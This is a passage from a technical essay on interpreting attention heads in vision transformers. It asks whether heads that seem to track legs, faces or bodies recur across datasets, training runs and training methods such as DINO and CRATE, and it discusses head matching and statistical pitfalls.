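One remedy is to use more varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next word, and addresses the BERT illusion by showing that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if it reached its highest values in only one kind of text. For "Legs", I would want separate scores on photographs, drawings and furniture, since a single average could hide a complete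 failure on one of them.

### Birds, aircraft and cars

A 2026 method for recognising fine differences between images gives some evidence on how heads depend on the dataset. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition*, wanted to give DINOv2 a closer look at a few important patches, and they used attention heads to find them. They fine-tuned the last two blocks of the model to sort images of birds, aircraft or cars. Then, for each image, they took every head h in the last layer, removed the patches it attended to most, and measured how far the image's vector moved:

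$$d_h = \lVert x_{\text{original}} - x_{\text{without } h\text{'s patches}} \rVert$$

They selected the head with the largest distance and used its map as the training target for a small network that learned to choose patches. On birds, accuracy was 91.8 percent, compared with 89.0 percent when they chose patches from the average map of all heads.

The method selected some heads far more often than others, and the most frequently selected heads differed among birds, aircraft and cars. These differences could arise even if no head changed roles. If a head always attended to wings, the method might select it often for birds and aircraft but rarely for cars.

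The three cases differ in other ways. The fine-tuning could have altered the heads, and the method removed 25 of the 256 patches for birds, five for aircraft and two for cars. The distance also measures the importance of the patches rather than of the head's output, so two heads with the same brightest patches would get the same score even if one of them added nothing to [CLS].

So a list of important heads made from bird photographs shouldn't be reused for cars, but Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't show whether any head's role changed. To find out, we would keep the model's weights fixed and measure how selective one head is for one part in each dataset.

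### Finding a head again after retraining

After retraining, it is hard to know which head to look at, because head numbers are arbitrary. If "Legs" is head 0 in one run, a leg head in the next run could have any number.

Separate training runs can appear to agree on head numbers because heads in the same block stand out each time, even if the same number doesn't take the same role. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compares heads singled out in separate training runs of models that generate video. Two runs of the smaller model had five selected heads at the same layer and number, compared with 0.82 expected by chance, and two runs of a larger model had nine, compared with 3.32. But all five of the smaller model's matches and six of the larger model's nine were in the first block. Within that block, the overlap was about what chance would produce.

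Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do. They can show both models the same images and correlate the maps of each head in the first run with those of each head in the second. Two heads that always attend to the centre would correlate strongly, so the score should subtract the correlation between maps of different images:

$$s(A,B) = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \text{corr}(a_i, b_i) - \underset{i \ne j}{\text{mean}}\ \text{corr}(a_i, b_j)$$

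Here a_i and b_i are the maps of heads A and B for image i. If the maps correlate at 0.78 for the same image and 0.60 for different images, the score is only 0.18. The table below gives invented scores between three named heads and the heads of a second run.

| First run | Second run, head 0 | Second run, head 1 | Second run, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legs" | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Body" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
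| "Face" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If each head can have only one partner, the highest possible total score is 1.10, which comes from matching "Legs" with head 1, "Body" with head 0 and "Face" with head 2. But this search picks out chance resemblances along with real ones, so we have to recalculate the scores on new images. If the "Legs" score only drops from 0.50 to 0.47 while the "Body" score drops from 0.20 to 0.02, the "Body" match was probably luck.

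We can find the chance level by shuffling the images in the second run, so that every map is compared with one from a different image, and then repeating the search for the best matching. An untrained copy of the model would again be a useful baseline.

Even a good match doesn't show that the name carries over. Head 1 resembles both "Legs" and "Body", so the second run may have a single head for the whole animal. We would need to measure whether head 1 attends more to legs than to the rest of the animal, as we did for the original "Legs" head.

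The number of runs also limits the claim. A leg head that appears in all five runs could still appear in only 55 percent of runs overall, since a head with that rate would appear in all five about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Yu and colleagues name heads in one trained CRATE model, which shows that such heads can occur but gives almost no evidence of how often.

### What comes back in other runs

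In language models, some simple roles recur across training runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four training runs of a small model. The researchers grouped the heads of one run by how a measure of each head's complexity changed during training, then applied the same groups to the other three runs. The groups mostly fitted, though in one run a previous-token head fell into the current-token group. Every run had exactly one current-token head. Another type also appeared in all four runs, with two heads in two of them and one head in the other two.

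The layer can change too. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studies heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of language models with several training runs per size. These heads appeared at similar times during training but in quite different places in the network. A search for CRATE's leg head in a new run should therefore include every layer, and the chance level has to account for the larger number of heads searched.

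For vision transformers, *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) compares heads after limiting how much information attention can pass between patches. It measures similarity by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if one head's treatment of the images gives no information about the other's and 1 if the two treat the whole dataset identically. With the tightest limit, the active heads closely matched across three random seeds. Looser limits left more heads active. One model had four and another had 14, and few of the four closely resembled any of the 14.

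This last comparison is between models with different limits, so it doesn't measure how much heads vary between ordinary reruns. But it's plausible that heads vary less between runs when a model has very few usable ones, because there are fewer ways to divide the work. CRATE's attention has no such limit, so I wouldn't assume that it behaves like the tightly restricted model.

### Heads for faces, bodies and backgrounds

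The best evidence that part-like heads recur in vision transformers comes from a comparison with human eye movements. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 models on ImageNet, half with DINO and half with class labels. For each method, they did six runs with four layers, six with eight and six with 12.

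They showed the models a 77-second video that 104 people had watched while a device tracked their eyes. They treated the brightest point of a head's smoothed attention map as its gaze. To compare two gazes, they took the median distance between them over the video, then used these distances to calculate how far each head was from typical human viewing.

The five most human-like heads of each 12-layer DINO model were about as close to the centre of the human data as adults with typical development. The five most human-like heads of the label-trained models were much further away. Choosing the best five makes a model look more human than its average head, but this applied to both kinds of model. The results also held on a second set of films. Across all heads, distances from human gaze on the first video correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with those on drama clips, and at 0.79 to 0.91 with those on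 nature films.

In the analysis more relevant to naming, Yamamoto and colleagues pooled 144 heads from two late layers of each of the 12 DINO models with eight or 12 layers. They grouped the heads by the similarity of their maps, without using head numbers, and a set of 24 statistical criteria favoured three groups.

| Group | Heads | Where the heads attend | Closeness to human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
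| G1 | 24 | Faces, and other key points of a figure | Closest |
| G2 | 92 | Whole bodies, with sharp outlines | Intermediate |
| G3 | 28 | Background | Furthest |

The researchers interpreted the groups by looking at maps, but also measured the preference for faces. In video scenes with people, the median share of viewing time on faces was 92 percent for G1 heads and 65 percent for adults. On 875 photographs of animals that the models hadn't seen in training, the figure for G1 heads was 85 percent. This is much better support than CRATE's "Face" head has, because it covers many heads, separate training runs and two kinds of image.

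The 12 models have 24 G1 heads in total, an average of two per model, but that doesn't mean every training run produced one. The name "face" is also too narrow, because G1 heads responded to any object that differed from its neighbours in colour, size, shape or orientation, and even to a square that differed only in the direction of its hatching. They may be responding to the most conspicuous point of a figure, which in a photograph of an animal is usually the face.

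None of the three groups is for legs or ears. The grouping is too coarse to separate a single leg head, so one could be among the 92 body heads. But the analysis gives no sign that DINO training regularly produces leg heads.

The same method could test for one. The animal photographs came from a dataset with marked eyes and feet, and Yamamoto and colleagues used the eyes and added the mouths. Their score for a target at position ξ, when the brightest point of the map is at v, is

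$$\omega = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - \xi \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 30 \text{ pixels}$$

with the scores scaled down if several nearby targets add up to more than 1. A head whose brightest point is exactly on a foot scores 1. At 30 pixels away it scores 0.61, and at 60 pixels 0.14. On these images, 256 pixels on a side, 30 pixels is a generous margin, and a small animal's foot could be that close to its belly. Feet are also only part of the leg. Still, anyone with CRATE's weights could score head 0 this way without drawing any new outlines.

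Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that face heads form because faces are so common in ImageNet. In a random sample of 1,000 training images, 98 had a recognisable human face and 388 had animals with recognisable heads and faces. They argue that the presence of a face is most informative when about half the images have one. If they are right, a model trained on images of cars shouldn't develop face heads. But the models they trained with labels were trained on the same images and had more dispersed attention, so the frequency of faces can't be the whole explanation.

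### What the training method changes

The training method affects where heads attend even when the architecture stays the same. Walmer and colleagues found central blobs in the average attention maps of DINO and MoCo, but more varied maps in MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) changes DINOv2's training so that different heads attend more to different areas of the image, while still attending selectively to certain content. In such a model, one head might attend to legs on the left and another to legs on the right, so neither could be named a general leg head.

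In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained a large vision transformer on ImageNet with different components of DINO's training method removed, which helps to explain which components give a model information about object parts. To test for this information, they took a point that annotators had marked on one object and found the most similar patch token in a picture of another object of the same kind. They counted a match as correct if it was within a tenth of the image's longer side from the right place.

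| Training | Classification accuracy | Correct part matches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2: two large and eight small crops, plus prediction of hidden patches | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| DINO: two large and eight small crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Two large crops only | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| One crop in four versions, with altered colours and similar changes | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| One large and eight small crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
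| Crops from two different images of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
| Prediction of hidden patches only | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Two large, differently placed crops of the same image were enough for almost all of DINO's part matching. The small crops mainly improved classification. Predicting hidden patches helped a lot when added to the rest, but was useless on its own.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model represents parts. Leaving out the prediction of hidden patches lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and part matching by 10.5 points. Part matching also rose with model size, from 24.8 percent in the Small model to 42.5 percent in the Large one, under the DINOv2 recipe with 16-pixel patches.

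These figures are for patch tokens, so they show whether a model has the features a leg head would need, but not whether any head uses them.

I don't think the poor result for crops from different images of one class counts against CRATE, even though CRATE learned only from class labels. Sunagad and colleagues tested only DINO-style training, and when Walmer and colleagues clustered patch tokens by part, the model trained with class labels did best.

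### Does CRATE's design produce part heads?

Yu and colleagues have good evidence that CRATE's design changes its attention maps. They trained CRATE and the standard transformer on the same data, with the same optimiser and number of steps, so none of these can explain why CRATE outlined objects better.

They also swapped the components one at a time. CRATE uses a shared projection in its attention step and replaces the MLP with a step that rewrites each token as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The table shows the best-head scores for object outlines, in percent, for the four small models these swaps give.

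| | CRATE's dictionary step | Standard MLP |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE's attention | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Standard attention | 18.4 | 14.1 |

CRATE's attention adds 7.9 points when the model has a standard MLP and 5.5 when it has the dictionary step. The dictionary step adds 4.3 points with standard attention and 1.9 with CRATE's. The shared projection in CRATE's attention seems to matter more than the dictionary step.

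Both components were needed on a second test, finding objects in COCO from the models' internal features. CRATE's average precision was 0.8 out of 100, and it fell to 0.2 with a standard MLP and to 0.0 with standard attention. These scores are very low, and another table in the same paper gives the small CRATE 1.1 on what seems to be the same test, so I wouldn't read much into the exact differences.

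CRATE's advantage over the label-trained standard transformer also shrinks with size, from 9.8 points for the Small versions to 4.4 for the Base versions. The named heads are in the Base version, for which Yu and colleagues didn't report component swaps.

When trained with a different method, DINO, the standard transformer scored 27.0 in the Small version and 27.3 in the Base version, above every CRATE model in the comparison. So shared projections aren't necessary for maps that outline objects, though they help when the training uses only class labels.

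Yu and colleagues also say that the parsing of objects into parts and wholes "emerges from the white-box design of CRATE". Best-head scores for whole objects can't support this claim, because a change of design could raise every score in the table without producing a head that picks out legs.

Results from other models make the strongest form of the claim less likely. Yamamoto and colleagues found heads that favour faces and others that favour bodies in DINO models with separate query, key and value projections, and Vaze and colleagues found apparent beak and belly heads after fine-tuning a standard model on birds. It is still a reasonable hypothesis that CRATE's design makes part heads more common or more selective under ordinary training with labels, and the four models in the table are the right ones to test it on.

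To compare CRATE with the standard transformer, a researcher would train each several times, choose the best leg head in each run on one set of images, and measure its gain over position on another. Suppose five runs of CRATE gave gains of 2.1, 1.3, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.9, and five runs of the standard transformer gave 1.4, 1.1, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.3. The averages are 1.66 and 1.34. The difference of 0.32 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so even ten runs wouldn't settle whether CRATE's design makes leg heads better. With one run of each, the researcher could easily have got 1.2 from CRATE and 1.7 from the standard transformer, and concluded that CRATE's design makes them worse.
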